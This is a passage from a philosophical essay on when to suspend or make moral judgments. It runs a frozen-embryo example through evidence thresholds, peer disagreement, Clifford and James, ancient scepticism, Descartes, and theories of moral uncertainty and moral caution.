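Unlike Sextus, most modern epistemologists think a moderate lean toward one answer can settle a question if it is strong enough, and they have tried to say how strong it must be. The wife in the earlier example thinks, after months of argument, that discarding the embryos is probably permissible. Whether she should now judge that it is depends on her evidence, how bad a mistake would be, what she would gain by waiting, and whether equally competent people disagree with her. The evidence comes first, because if it is conclusive she has little reason to consider the rest.

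### Does the evidence settle it?

People use "suspending judgment" to mean either withholding full belief or being completely neutral, and the two require different evidence. Simion (2024), in *Inquiry and Permissible Suspension*, holds that a person may withhold full belief in a claim whenever her evidence is too weak to justify believing it. She may be completely neutral, with a credence of 0.5, only when the evidence on the two sides is equally weighty, which the Pyrrhonists called equipollence. So if the wife's evidence makes it 70% likely that discarding is permissible, she may decline to believe it, but she should not say that she has no idea.

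Simion adds that having the right evidence is not enough, because someone can have balanced evidence and be undecided for another reason, such as wishful thinking. If the wife stayed undecided because she dreaded telling her husband what she thought, her indecision would fit the evidence only by luck.

When the evidence for and against a claim is exactly balanced, a person should not pick a side. In *Practical Reasons, Theoretical Reasons, and Permissive and Prohibitive Balancing*, Brunero notes that philosophers often contrast this with balanced reasons for action. A couple with equally strong reasons to discard their embryos and to donate them to research may toss a coin to choose, but they may not use one to decide whether an embryo has a claim to life. Questions of value often involve both belief and action, since "What should we do?" can call for a choice or for a belief about which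 choice is better. A couple can therefore choose at random while believing that neither option is better.

Evidence that only slightly favors a claim is not enough for belief. Gilbert Harman thought this made belief unlike action, since we may act on reasons that only just outweigh the reasons against. Schroeder (2008), in *Stakes, Withholding, and the Subject-Sensitivity of 'Knows'*, replies that Harman overlooked the option of withholding. There are reasons to withhold as well as reasons to disbelieve, and the evidence for a claim has to outweigh both. On Schroeder's view, reasons to withhold come mainly from how bad it would be to be wrong.

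### What would a mistake cost?

Someone who wants to believe truths and avoid falsehoods has to trade one aim against the other. She could believe every truth by believing everything, and avoid every falsehood by believing nothing. To make the trade explicit, suppose that a true judgment scores +1, withholding scores 0, and a false judgment scores −λ, where λ (lambda) is the penalty for error. If her credence in a claim is p, she expects a score of

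p − λ(1 − p)

from judging it true. This is more than the 0 she would get by withholding only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), so she should judge only when her credence exceeds that threshold.

The wife's credence that discarding is permissible is 0.7. If λ is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and she expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from judging that it is permissible, so she should judge. If λ is 4, the threshold is 0.8 and she expects 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so she should withhold, even though her evidence and confidence are the same.

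In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst derives a more general form of the rule, which he credits to an earlier proof by Kenny Easwaran. If a true belief is worth T and a false one F, where F is negative, the threshold is −F/(T − F). Dorst treats each belief as a bet that returns T if the belief is true and F if it is false, and shows that someone who maximises expected accuracy will take every bet with positive expected value and reject those with negative expected value.

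The rule does not specify λ. Dorst argues that it must be greater than 1. If it were smaller, someone about to toss a fair coin could come out ahead by believing both that it will land heads and that it will land tails, since one belief is sure to be true and the other false. That would be absurd, but Skipper, in *Belief Gambles in Epistemic Decision Theory*, thinks the general ban on such gambles is surprisingly hard to justify. His Mr. Hazard has no evidence about whether the number of stars is odd or even, but forms an opinion anyway on the principle of nothing ventured, nothing gained. If he turns out to be right, he will have done better than a cautious person who withheld judgment. If he cares equally about gaining truth and avoiding error, he expects to break even.

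Dorst's coin example is a fair reason to keep λ above 1, at least for anyone who thinks believing a contradiction is worse than having no opinion. But it doesn't help the wife choose between a λ of 1.5 and a λ of 4, and a credence of 0.7 is high enough for her to judge at 1.5 but not at 4.

Dorst thinks the penalty also changes with the question. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, of which Steve holds 480 and 520 other people hold one each. If people are asked who they think will win, they can naturally say "Steve", though they are less than 50% confident that he will. If they are asked whether they think Steve will win or lose, they say he will lose. On Dorst's account, asking "who?" invites a best guess, which lowers the penalty for naming the wrong person. The same can happen with values. A couple may sincerely tell a nurse that they think donation is right when this is only their best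 guess, and the nurse would be mistaken to treat it as a judgment they are ready to act on.

So far λ has measured how bad it is to be wrong as such. Schroeder also counts the practical consequences of being wrong. In a pair of cases he takes from Jason Stanley, Hannah and her wife Sarah drive past their bank on a Friday and see long queues. Hannah was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she expects it to be open tomorrow. If it doesn't matter whether they deposit their pay by then, she seems to know that the bank will be open. If they will miss an important bill unless they deposit their pay by Saturday, and Sarah points out that banks change their hours, Hannah seems not to know it, though her evidence is the same. According to Schroeder, this is because the bill gives her more reason to withhold.

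He also points out that how bad a mistake is depends on its direction. If Hannah wrongly believes that the bank will be closed, she only waits in a queue today. If the wife mistakenly judges that discarding is permissible, she may destroy something with a claim to life, whereas if she mistakenly judges that it is wrong, she may pay for years of storage. She might therefore use a λ of 4 for judging it permissible and 1 for judging it wrong. She would then withhold judgment if she had a credence of 0.7 that it is permissible, but she would judge it wrong if she had a credence of 0.7 that it is wrong.

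This lopsided result illustrates why some philosophers deny that practical consequences bear on belief. The harm a moral mistake would do is not evidence about morality, just as an unpaid bill is not evidence about a bank's opening hours. Anyone who holds the traditional view of justification will therefore ignore such consequences when judging whether a belief is justified. Stephanie Leary argues that people who accept practical reasons for belief can explain the bank cases without giving up that view. On her account, Hannah ought to withhold only in a practical or all-things-considered sense, and the reasons her evidence gives her are unchanged.

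Schroeder and Leary can still agree about what the wife should do. Putting off a judgment is an action, so its good and bad effects can properly count for or against it even if they don't change what the evidence supports. But she should not let fear of a mistake lower her credence from 0.7 to 0.5, because she would then be counting the harm of a mistake twice, once in λ and again in p.

### Will better evidence or a clearer head come soon?

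Someone whose credence is above the threshold may still do better to wait. If the patient in McGrath's skin test case, which he borrows from Schroeder, has a credence of 0.7 that her spots are harmless, and λ is 1, her expected score from judging today is 0.4. She is sure to score 1 if she waits for the conclusive result and judges accordingly, so waiting is better unless the delay itself lowers her score by more than 0.6.

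It can also be worth waiting until one can think more clearly, but only if there is time to do that thinking before the decision is due. In the case adapted from Raz, McGrath specifies that the tired person comparing insurance plans at midnight need not decide until the following evening and will have time to think during the day. If the deadline were one in the morning, she would have no reason to wait, even if she reasons better after breakfast.

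For McGrath, a coming result or a clearer head is a reason to postpone judgment, not a reason to be agnostic, so the patient's credence should stay at 0.7 while she waits. But sometimes a person should also put off estimating probabilities. He imagines someone so impaired that even her degrees of confidence are likely to be unjustified, and calls her situation an "epistemic tragedy" if she cannot avoid having an opinion. He thinks some people can avoid it. A juror who puts the defendant's guilt firmly out of her mind until the end of the trial seems to have no degree of confidence about it. A couple whose treatment failed last week might do the same with the question of whether discarding embryos is wrong, since they would gain little from asking each other how likely it is and might remember the answers.

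McHugh (2023), in *Incoherence, inquiry, and suspension*, argues that a reason to look into a question is not always a reason to suspend judgment on it. He is responding to Eva Schmidt, who argues that finding a conflict among your beliefs gives you a reason to reopen the matter, and therefore to suspend judgment on all of the conflicting beliefs. For example, a husband may believe that every embryo is a person, and also that he and his wife did nothing wrong in creating more embryos than they could use, then realize that he cannot consistently hold both beliefs. On Schmidt's view, he should suspend judgment on both while he works it out.

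McHugh points out that when two beliefs conflict, the evidence for one is evidence against the other, and may support giving up just one of them. He also doubts that a reason to inquire into a question is a reason to suspend judgment about it. If you need to stop at a shop, you have a reason to find out whether it closes soon, but your errand doesn't give you a reason to be neutral about when it closes. And an inquirer may be able to set a belief aside while she investigates without giving it up. McHugh adds that a conflict among beliefs may not even be a reason to inquire. Someone with inconsistent beliefs about the lengths of the blades of grass in her garden can leave them as they are.

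McHugh distinguishes settled suspension, in which someone ends an inquiry without believing either answer, from transitional suspension, which lasts only while she inquires. He takes the second idea from Staffel. Reasons for settled suspension compete with reasons for belief, while reasons for transitional suspension seem to bear on whether to keep inquiring. A reason to look into what reliable experts say therefore doesn't counterbalance their testimony. The husband's conflict matters far more than the grass, so he has a good reason to re-examine his beliefs. But if he finds much better support for one of them, he should keep it, and the conflict is no longer a reason to remain undecided.

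### Do equally competent people disagree?

The wife may also have evidence about herself. In *Suspension, Higher-Order Evidence, and Defeat*, Lord and Sylvan distinguish evidence for or against a hypothesis from higher-order evidence, which bears on how rationally one is inquiring into it. For instance, someone may know that she tends to make mistakes in a certain kind of reasoning. Disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter, is also higher-order evidence.

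In a well-known example from David Christensen, two friends at a restaurant work out their equal shares of the bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. On the conciliatory view, both should become much less confident in their answers. Neither can dismiss the other's answer by appealing to her own calculation, because the disagreement is a reason to doubt that calculation. On the steadfast view, which Thomas Kelly defended in early work, the friend who calculated correctly may remain confident, because the figures on the bill still support her answer. Steadfast philosophers also point out that epistemologists disagree about conciliation, so its defenders should be unsure of it by their own standard.

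The conciliatory view seems right about the bill, since the friend who made the slip feels just as sure of her sum. But a conciliatory thinker need not always suspend judgment. Suppose the wife has a credence of 0.7 that discarding is permissible, and her sister, whose judgment she trusts as much as her own, has a credence of 0.5. If she averages the two, her credence falls to 0.6. With a λ of 1, she should still judge discarding permissible. With a λ of 2, the threshold is about 0.67, so the disagreement should move her from judging to withholding.

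The friends in the restaurant know that they are peers because they have checked their sums with a calculator many times. We can't check judgments about embryos this way, so we tend to rate other people's moral judgment by how often they agree with us. Adam Elga argues that this limits how far we must conciliate. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related questions, so each already thinks that the other has often been wrong, and neither has to count the other as a peer.

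Elga's argument explains how someone can be conciliatory without giving up every moral view that others reject. But it also lets any close-knit group discount all outsiders. The Greek father and the Sarmatians who tattoo their infants could use it to dismiss each other. The wife should give more weight to disagreement from someone who shares most of her values, such as a husband or a sister, because it is harder to discount.

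The wife can also ask her sister for reasons, whereas the friends in the restaurant have only each other's totals. If she finds nothing in those reasons that she had not considered, she has some basis for keeping her view, though she may be a poor judge of arguments she dislikes. Their disagreement suggests that one of them is mistaken if the question is what embryos are owed, but both could be right if each is asking what she herself would value after ideal reflection.

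### Can it be wrong to withhold?

A person could cite the harm a mistake would do, the prospect of more evidence and the existence of critics as reasons never to judge anything. Simion's *Permissible Suspension and Evidence Resistance* (2024) concerns people who withhold judgment despite having sufficient evidence. Her standard examples are people who remain undecided about climate change or the safety of vaccines.

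Simion first rejects the rule that one should suspend judgment on whatever one does not know. Knowing something requires believing it, so the rule would justify any suspension of judgment, whatever the reason for it. Suppose someone refuses to believe the experts on climate change because of political bias. Since he does not believe that the climate is changing, he does not know it, so under the rule he should keep suspending judgment.

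Her main example is Gabriel, a scientist who discounts whatever his female colleagues say. One of his experiments strongly supports a hypothesis and a second strongly supports its negation, so he reasonably suspends judgment. Then his colleague Dana discovers a serious flaw in the second experiment and tells him about it. Gabriel ignores her and remains undecided, though his suspension is no longer justified. Simion thinks it would be no more justified if he had stopped listening when Dana began to talk and never heard about the flaw.

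Simion's own view is that suspending judgment is justified when it results from a properly functioning capacity for gaining knowledge. Such a capacity produces belief when there is enough evidence and suspension when there is not. It also takes up easily available evidence, which Gabriel's does not. Her view does not require people to notice everything, however. In an example from Friedman, someone stands outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. Simion adds a man in a green hat who walks out of the station unnoticed. She holds that the person counting has done nothing wrong, because human attention is too limited to take in both.

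By this standard, a couple can be undecided about their embryos without having read every philosopher on personhood. But they would be at fault if they kept saying they needed to know whether the embryos were still viable while leaving a letter from the clinic unopened.

It is clearly unreasonable, rather than careful, to refuse to say whether slavery was wrong until philosophers agree on the foundations of ethics. The same is true of the employer in McGrath's example who suspends judgment, out of prejudice, on whether a candidate from another social group is suitable. Simion's account is harder to apply when people disagree about what the evidence is. Flores's *Resistance to Evidence, by Mona Simion* describes Simion's stated goal as a theory that correctly classifies cases of *intuitively* impermissible resistance and explains what is wrong with them. Nearly everyone has the same intuition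 about Gabriel. But a Catholic and a utilitarian may each think that a couple undecided about embryos is ignoring something obvious, and they will disagree about what it is.

### Clifford, James and questions that cannot wait

The question of how much error to risk for the sake of truth goes back to two nineteenth-century essays. In *The Ethics of Belief*, Clifford describes a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old and poorly built emigrant ship and sends it to sea. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe. He concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence.

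William James answered that a person who waits for sufficient evidence will miss many truths. Skipper restates the dispute as one about how to weigh seeking truth against avoiding error. In terms of the threshold rule, Clifford recommends a high λ for everyone, while James thinks that reason does not require any particular λ and that each of us sets it by temperament. In a passage reprinted in PBS's *The Question of God*, James says that leaving a question open is "itself a passional decision" and carries the same risk of losing the truth as deciding yes or no.

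In *The Will to Believe*, James permits belief without proof only when a person faces what he calls a genuine option, a choice between two hypotheses that is living, forced and momentous. An option is living if both hypotheses have some appeal for the person choosing, forced if there is no way to avoid choosing, and momentous if the stakes are high and the chance may not come again. He thought that moral questions could not wait for the kind of proof our senses give.

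The couple's choice is living and momentous, and once the storage period ends it is also forced. But they are forced to do something with the embryos, not to believe anything about them. James tends to equate acting with believing, since he treats belief as, in practice, a willingness to act irrevocably. Clifford distinguishes them, and says that we sometimes have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not yet justify belief. Clifford seems right about this couple, who could discard their embryos and still doubt whether they should have. James is more persuasive when a good result depends on the belief itself. In one of his examples, a man who will not trust that others like him until he has proof may never make a friend.

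Schroeder's model allows for forced choices without giving up the threshold. In another version of the bank case, it is twenty minutes to noon on Saturday. One of the bank's two branches is open until noon, and Hannah and Sarah have time to reach only one branch. Hannah remembers that the Chapala Street branch was open two weeks ago. This time she seems to know where to go even if the bill is important, because having no view would be as bad as having the wrong one. In a later paper, Schroeder predicts more cautiously that in forced choices, serious consequences of error will interfere with knowledge less, or not at all.

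We can add this penalty to the rule. Suppose λ is 4, but withholding now scores −1 instead of 0. At a credence of 0.7, the wife still expects −0.5 from judging, which is better than withholding. The threshold has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. But she should not make this adjustment just because the clinic has set a deadline. If she can act on her credence of 0.7 without making up her mind, withholding belief carries no extra penalty, and the threshold stays at 0.8.

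*The Cliffordian Virtue* defends Clifford on different grounds. It starts from the premise that people should not perform some acts, and considers what would follow if they could still believe anything at all. The shipowner illustrates the danger, since once he believed his ship was sound he had no reason to keep her in port. The paper also argues that the duty to acquire relevant truths supports avoiding "over-believing", so the two aims that James set against each other may conflict less than he thought. That is plausible for people who stop looking once they have an opinion. But someone may learn more by committing to a view and hearing it criticised than by withholding judgment, and Clifford's advice would deprive her of that.

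### Suspending judgment well

A person could apply all of these tests and still decide badly, by misjudging how reliable her 0.7 is or by always finding one more expert to consult. Ernest Sosa describes the skill she would need. As Simion explains his view, a judgment is an attempt, like an archer's shot, and an attempt is "apt" if it succeeds through the agent's competence and not by luck. Diana the huntress has to choose her shots well in addition to aiming well, and she can go wrong by taking a shot that is too risky in the wind or by passing up one she would have made. Sosa thinks a person who deliberates about a question likewise aims to answer it if, and only if, her answer would be apt. She does well to suspend judgment when she can see that she lacks the competence to answer.

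On this account, suspending judgment is the same kind of achievement as judging well. Someone who always withholds is like a huntress who never shoots and so never misses. But Sosa assesses only the attempts people make. He treats whether to take up a question at all as a matter of "intellectual ethics", much as an exhausted tennis player's decision to withdraw is not a tennis decision. Simion objects that this excuses Gabriel, who never takes up the question of what Dana told him and whose prejudice does in fact leave him unable to judge it competently.

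Sosa answers that Gabriel is negligent, like someone who adds a long list of numbers in his head with a calculator beside him. Simion replies that more reliable methods are nearly always available. If my flatmate calls from the kitchen that we have milk, I could go and look, but I am not negligent if I take his word. Sosa has since restricted the charge to cases where the original performance was inadequate. Simion still thinks Sosa cannot explain what goes wrong when a fair-minded and excellent scientist ignores a colleague just once, since even an excellent competence sometimes fails. She concludes that we should also assess people by the attempts they should have made and the competences they should have had. That seems right, and it is a reason not to praise a couple for suspending judgment merely because they are confused, if an hour with a counsellor would have cleared things up.

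Sosa's model fits questions of value less well in another respect. Diana sees whether her arrow hits, so she can learn which shots to take. A couple who discard their embryos may never find out whether they judged correctly, and regret or relief is weak evidence either way, so they have few chances to learn how far to trust their sense of when they are ready to judge.

Aristotle's account of virtue needs less feedback of this kind. He holds that a virtue of character lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness, and we can similarly place good suspension between haste and indecision. What counts as too much varies with the person and the case, so the mean is not a fixed midpoint and does not supply a value for λ or a number of months. Aristotle leaves that to practical wisdom, and a sceptic could fairly object that this only renames the problem.

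Still, Aristotle gives advice that people can follow without knowing exactly where the mean lies. He tells them to notice which extreme they tend toward and pull themselves the other way, as one straightens warped wood. A wife who has regretted several quick decisions should wait somewhat longer than she thinks she needs to. If her husband has left the clinic's letters unanswered for three years, he should decide a little before he feels ready.

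## Acting while the question is still open

Someone with good reason to put off a judgment may still have to act. The couple with frozen embryos may be waiting to see a counsellor when the clinic's bill arrives, and they will either pay it or not. Ancient critics of scepticism thought that a person who suspended judgment could not act at all, an objection historians call the apraxia charge, after the Greek word for inaction.

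### The charge that sceptics cannot act

The charge rests on a Stoic theory of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010), the Stoics distinguished three movements of the mind: impression, assent and impulse. Suppose a thirsty woman sees a cup of water and has the impression that she should drink it. She assents, meaning she accepts the impression as true. Her assent is also an impulse to drink, and she drinks unless something stops her. A sceptic withholds assent, so on this theory she has the impression but no impulse to drink.

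The Stoics insisted that action requires assent because they held that assent, unlike our impressions, is up to us, and that this makes our actions our own. If a sceptic did manage to move without assenting, the Stoics would say that she was behaving like an animal or a growing plant.

Taken literally, the charge applies only to someone who suspends judgment about everything, and the couple believe plenty of things about their clinic, their bank balance and each other. But a narrower version applies to them. Whether they discard the embryos or keep paying, they seem to be treating the question as settled, one way or the other. They need to explain how they can act sensibly without having reached a verdict.

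### Arcesilaus and Carneades on what seems reasonable

Arcesilaus, who led Plato's Academy in the third century BCE, denied that action requires assent. Plutarch gives the argument in *Adversus Coloten*. To act, a person needs an impression of something that suits her and an impulse toward it. She keeps both when she suspends judgment, because impressions arise involuntarily and impulses follow directly from them. She gives up only opinion, the source of error. For example, a sceptic can leave a room by the door without walking into the wall, because she sees the door and doesn't need to add a belief about it.

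This account works well for simple cases like using a door. On harder matters, people have conflicting impressions, and someone who felt an impulse from each would be unable to act. Arcesilaus therefore added that the sceptic follows the "reasonable" (*eulogon*). She considers her options and takes the one that looks more plausible, without concluding that it is correct. Because this allows her to deliberate, it also answers the complaint that she acts like an animal. On this view, a couple could find it reasonable to pay for three more months of embryo storage while having no opinion about what anyone owes embryos.

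We know little about what Arcesilaus thought made an option reasonable. If the sceptic relies on the same arguments that led her to suspend judgment, and they are evenly balanced, no option will look more reasonable than another. If she relies on other considerations, such as cost, her choice will depend on those instead. A couple who stop paying because money is short may be acting reasonably, but they have used cost to decide a question that they thought was about something else.

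Carneades, a later head of the Academy, gave more detailed guidance. He told the sceptic to follow "convincing" impressions and to check them more carefully when more is at stake. In ordinary matters, an impression need only be convincing. In more important ones, it must also fit with the impressions around it. In matters that affect her happiness, she must examine it and the surrounding impressions closely and find it no less convincing afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man looking for a rope in a dark room. He sees a coiled object that could be a rope or a snake, so he looks closely and pokes it with a stick before he picks it up.

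Carneades lets a person act on an uncertain impression and tells her how carefully to check it first. But we have no test like the stick for questions of value. A slaveholder's impression that slavery was acceptable may have fitted everything else he had been taught, and he could have examined it for years without finding it less convincing. Carneades reportedly gave two speeches in Rome, arguing for justice one day and against it the next. If both were convincing, his listeners' impressions would have depended on which speech they had heard last.

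His followers also disagreed about whether "approving" a convincing impression means believing it. Clitomachus thought it did not, while Philo and Metrodorus thought Carneades allowed some kind of belief. If Philo and Metrodorus were right, Carneades answered the charge partly by suspending judgment less. The couple could accept that more easily than a strict sceptic could. Cicero reports that Carneades let even a wise person hold opinions, provided she fully understood that they were only opinions.

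### Sextus and the tyrant

Sextus Empiricus replied that sceptics live by appearances, guided by four things. Nature enables them to perceive and think. Feelings move them, as when hunger leads them to eat. They follow laws and customs, for example by treating piety as good. They also learn skills, so a sceptical physician can treat patients as her teachers did. Sceptics follow all four without holding that any of them is correct.

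This permits most of an ordinary life, including religious observance. *The Practical Price of Pyrrhonism* (2023) argues that it may not permit a calm one, because a reflective Pyrrhonist would come to wonder whether her everyday beliefs use concepts that carry controversial theoretical commitments. She would have to suspend judgment about that too. She could then never be confident that she was living without the beliefs she meant to avoid, and this would trouble her.

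The more serious difficulty concerns moral dissent. In *Against the Ethicists*, Sextus reports an objection about a tyrant who orders a sceptic to do something unspeakable. The sceptic must either refuse and choose death, or obey to avoid torture. Either way, he chooses one thing and avoids another, which the critics thought required beliefs about good and bad. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius records a version in which the sceptic is ordered to butcher his own father.

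Sextus answers that the sceptic will choose according to the preconceptions his country's laws and customs have given him, since he does not live by philosophical reasoning. He adds that the sceptic will bear the hardship more easily than a Dogmatist, because he does not also believe that what is happening to him is bad by nature.

Many readers have taken this as advice to conform. Richard Bett argues that anyone who challenges the status quo needs dispositions at odds with the prevailing norms, and that Sextus names those norms as a main influence on the sceptic's dispositions. Stéphane Marchand disagrees in *Sextus Empiricus : les effets politiques de la suspension du jugement* (2014). He reads Sextus as describing how people act, since recommending conformity would itself be a dogma. Customs also conflict, and each of us belongs to several groups with their own customs. A sceptic may be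 both a physician and an Athenian, for example. Marchand finds some support in Sextus's use of the Greek word *tuchon*, which some translators render as "perhaps" but he translates as "case by case". On his reading, we cannot say in advance whether the sceptic will obey.

Machuca adds that a sceptic's upbringing may have taught him to oppose authority. Martha Nussbaum would still not rely on him, because she thinks someone who regards his inclinations as mere habit is less likely to stand by them than someone who believes they are justified. Machuca replies that habits acquired in childhood can be harder to dislodge than conclusions reached by reflection.

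Marchand and Machuca are right that living by custom does not mean obeying the tyrant. Sextus describes the deed the tyrant orders as forbidden, so a sceptic who follows his country's laws has some reason to refuse. But Sextus gives the sceptic very little basis for resisting a custom that is itself unjust. A woman raised among slaveholders who has never met an abolitionist, for example, has no custom to set against slavery. If an argument against it began to persuade her, the Pyrrhonist method would require her to look for an equally convincing argument in its favour.

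### Descartes's temporary lodgings

René Descartes set out to discard his opinions and rebuild them on firmer ground. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he compares this to rebuilding a house, during which the owner needs somewhere else to live. He therefore adopted a provisional moral code of three or four maxims to live by in the meantime.

Descartes's first maxim was to obey the laws and customs of his country, keep the religion of his childhood, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions that the most sensible people around him acted on. He preferred moderate opinions partly because, if they turned out wrong, he would be less far from the right ones. He also counted any promise that would limit his later freedom as an extreme, because he expected his judgment to improve.

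The second was to act firmly once he had decided, even on a doubtful opinion. Travellers lost in a forest, he says, should walk as straight as they can in one direction rather than wander about or stand still. They may not arrive where they wanted to go, but they will probably end up somewhere better than the middle of the forest. The third was to master himself rather than fortune, and to change his desires rather than the order of the world. He then reviewed the occupations open to him and decided to continue with his own, the search for truth.

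Like Sextus, Descartes relied on custom, but he planned to stop. He says he would not have been content to follow other people's opinions for a moment had he not intended to examine them when the time came. He also thinks a person can act firmly while unsure that she is right. The couple could follow him by agreeing to pay for one more year and not reopening the argument every evening, though both still doubt that they are right.

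His maxims work less well where respectable opinion is badly wrong. Someone who followed moderate opinion in a slaveholding society could still own slaves, and a person who changes her desires to suit the world may come to accept something she ought to oppose. The forest is also an easy case, because almost any way out will do. A traveler who might come out at the edge of a cliff should hold to one direction less firmly, depending on how likely the cliff is and how far she would fall.

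### Using credences to choose

Modern philosophers have tried to build likelihood and stakes into rules for choosing. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. MacAskill and his co-authors ask which option a rational and morally conscientious person with Alice's credences would prefer. They call that option "appropriate" because it may differ from the one that is right according to the true moral theory.

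Suppose the wife has 0.6 credence in the view that embryos have no claim on her and 0.4 in the view that they have a strong one. She can discard the embryos (A) or pay to store them for another year (B). The numbers below show how strongly each view recommends each option, which MacAskill and his co-authors call the option's choiceworthiness.

| | No claim (credence 0.6) | Strong claim (credence 0.4) | Expected score |
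|---|---|---|---|
| A: discard | +10 | −50 | −14 |
| B: pay for a year | +4 | +4 | +4 |

The simplest rule is to follow the most likely view. A is better than B on the view to which she gives a credence of 0.6, so she discards the embryos. She never has to weigh one view against another, but she also ignores how much worse A is than B if she is wrong. Her choice can even depend on how she counts views. If she splits the "no claim" view into two versions with a credence of 0.3 each, the "strong claim" view becomes the most likely and under this rule she should pay, even though her opinion about embryos hasn't changed.

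MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected choiceworthiness as a default rule. For each option, she multiplies the score each view gives it by her credence in that view and adds the results. For A this gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−50) = −14, and for B it gives 4, so she pays. The rule takes both likelihood and stakes into account, as people do when they buy insurance. It also gives great influence to unlikely views with enormous stakes. If she had a credence of only 0.01 in the "strong claim" view, but it scored A at −1,000, the expected score of A would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, and she should still pay. Anyone could then determine her choices by describing a large enough wrong, however implausible the description.

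Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested that she instead imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain, and on one version a lottery weighted by seats settles any disagreement that remains. With only one decision to make, they have nothing to trade, so the lottery would decide, and the "no claim" delegates, who prefer A, would have a 60% chance of getting it.

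Suppose the wife faces a second decision, between C, which scores +20 on the "no claim" view and −5 on the other, and D, which scores 0 on both. If lotteries settled both decisions, the "no claim" delegates could expect a total of 19.6 and the "strong claim" delegates −31.4. If they agree on B and C, their totals are 24 and −1. Both sides do better, and each has consulted only its own scores. The parliament therefore protects a minority view on the matters that are most serious according to that view. But the outcome depends on which decisions she puts before the parliament together and on what happens when the delegates disagree, and philosophers have not settled how she should choose either of these.

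### Whether the scores are comparable

To calculate an expected score, the wife has to assume that a point on one view is worth the same as a point on the other, but many moral views give her no reason to think so. MacAskill and colleagues explain that some views specify only the relative sizes of the differences between options. We can multiply all of such a view's scores by any positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing what the view implies. Similarly, 10 degrees Celsius and 50 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

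Multiplying the "no claim" scores by 10 gives A +100 and B +40. The view is the same, but the expected score of A is now 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 and B's is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 4 = 25.6, so she should discard the embryos. Any multiplier above 6 would reverse the original result. Other views only rank the options, so they have no scores to multiply. Several philosophers have concluded that comparing value across moral theories is meaningless.

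The objection is strongest when the views have little in common, such as a utilitarian theory and a religious prohibition, and weaker when they differ on only one point. If both of the wife's views agree about how bad it is to kill a child, and disagree only about whether an embryo counts as one, she can use the badness of killing a child as a common unit. That makes the comparison meaningful, though she may still find it hard to put a number on it.

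MacAskill and his co-authors accept that expectations are not always well defined, and propose other methods for those cases, modelled partly on voting. One method rescales each view's scores to have the same variance, so that each view has equal weight before credences are applied. If the wife applies this to A and B alone, the gap between them becomes the same size on both views, so the view with a credence of 0.6 wins and she discards the embryos after all. The method avoids arbitrary units, but in a choice between two options it also removes the difference in stakes that made the expected score attractive.

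### Moral caution

In *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* (2021), Matheson defends a principle that requires no scores. Matheson argues that a person should not do something if she has considered whether it is a serious moral wrong, ought, given her evidence, either to believe that it is or to suspend judgment, and knows that refraining would not be wrong.

In his main example, Vlad is operating a car crusher in a junkyard when his friend Lola screams that her daughter has climbed into the next car. Another friend, Marco, has not seen the girl but is quite sure she is not there. Vlad should suspend judgment about whether the girl is in the car, but he knows that there is nothing wrong with leaving it alone for a while. It would therefore be wrong to crush the car before checking, even if it is empty.

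Matheson applies the principle to moral disputes. Informed, intelligent and open-minded people disagree about whether eating meat is seriously wrong, so he thinks we should suspend judgment on it. Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to skip the meat at an ordinary meal, so he concludes that in most situations we should not eat it. He uses the same reasoning to argue that most people should give more to charity. For the couple, the principle gives suspended judgment a practical consequence that Sextus never gave it. If they ought to suspend judgment on whether discarding is seriously wrong, and they know that paying for another year is not, they should pay.

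The principle can also require people to defer to bad opinions. Matheson imagines a man in a society where the people who seem best placed to know disagree about whether interracial marriage is a serious wrong. Staying single is clearly permissible, so the principle seems to imply that he should not marry the woman he loves. Matheson considers accepting this as an unfortunate result of living among confused experts. He also offers a weaker principle, which applies only if refraining would not require a morally significant sacrifice from the person. This would allow the man to marry. It still implies that most people should avoid meat, but it applies much less often to abortion, because carrying a pregnancy can require such a sacrifice.

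The weaker principle is more plausible, but much depends on what counts as a significant cost. One more storage bill probably doesn't count, but ten more years of bills might, especially if one spouse cannot make other plans until the matter is settled.

### Is there anything wrong with moral risk?

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that moral recklessness is wrong. He compares two women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that probably contains syrup but may contain arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments and concluded that eating steak is permissible, which is true in the story, but she is not certain. Weatherson agrees that Carla would be wrong to use the bottle but thinks Martha may order the steak.

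One of Weatherson's arguments concerns the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Suppose Martha is sure of this principle, sure that eating vegetables is permissible, and almost sure that eating meat is. She can then work out that eating meat is wrong, so she cannot coherently be almost sure that it is permissible. Weatherson thinks it absurd for the principle to rule out this uncertainty. But the argument does not clearly refute Matheson, because Vlad can be certain that crushing the car now would be reckless, and therefore wrong, while still being unsure whether it would be the much graver wrong of killing a child.

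Weatherson's main argument is about motives and draws on Michael Smith's claim that good people care about things like honesty and their children's welfare, and that caring only about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is a "fetish". A good person rescues a drowning child for the child's sake. But Martha does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and in the story she has no need to. Weatherson concludes that she could turn down the steak only out of concern for morality as such. He compares her to Bruce, who would enjoy playing video games with friends more than visiting an art gallery. Weatherson thinks the possibility that "higher" pleasures contribute more to welfare would be a strange reason for Bruce to choose the gallery.

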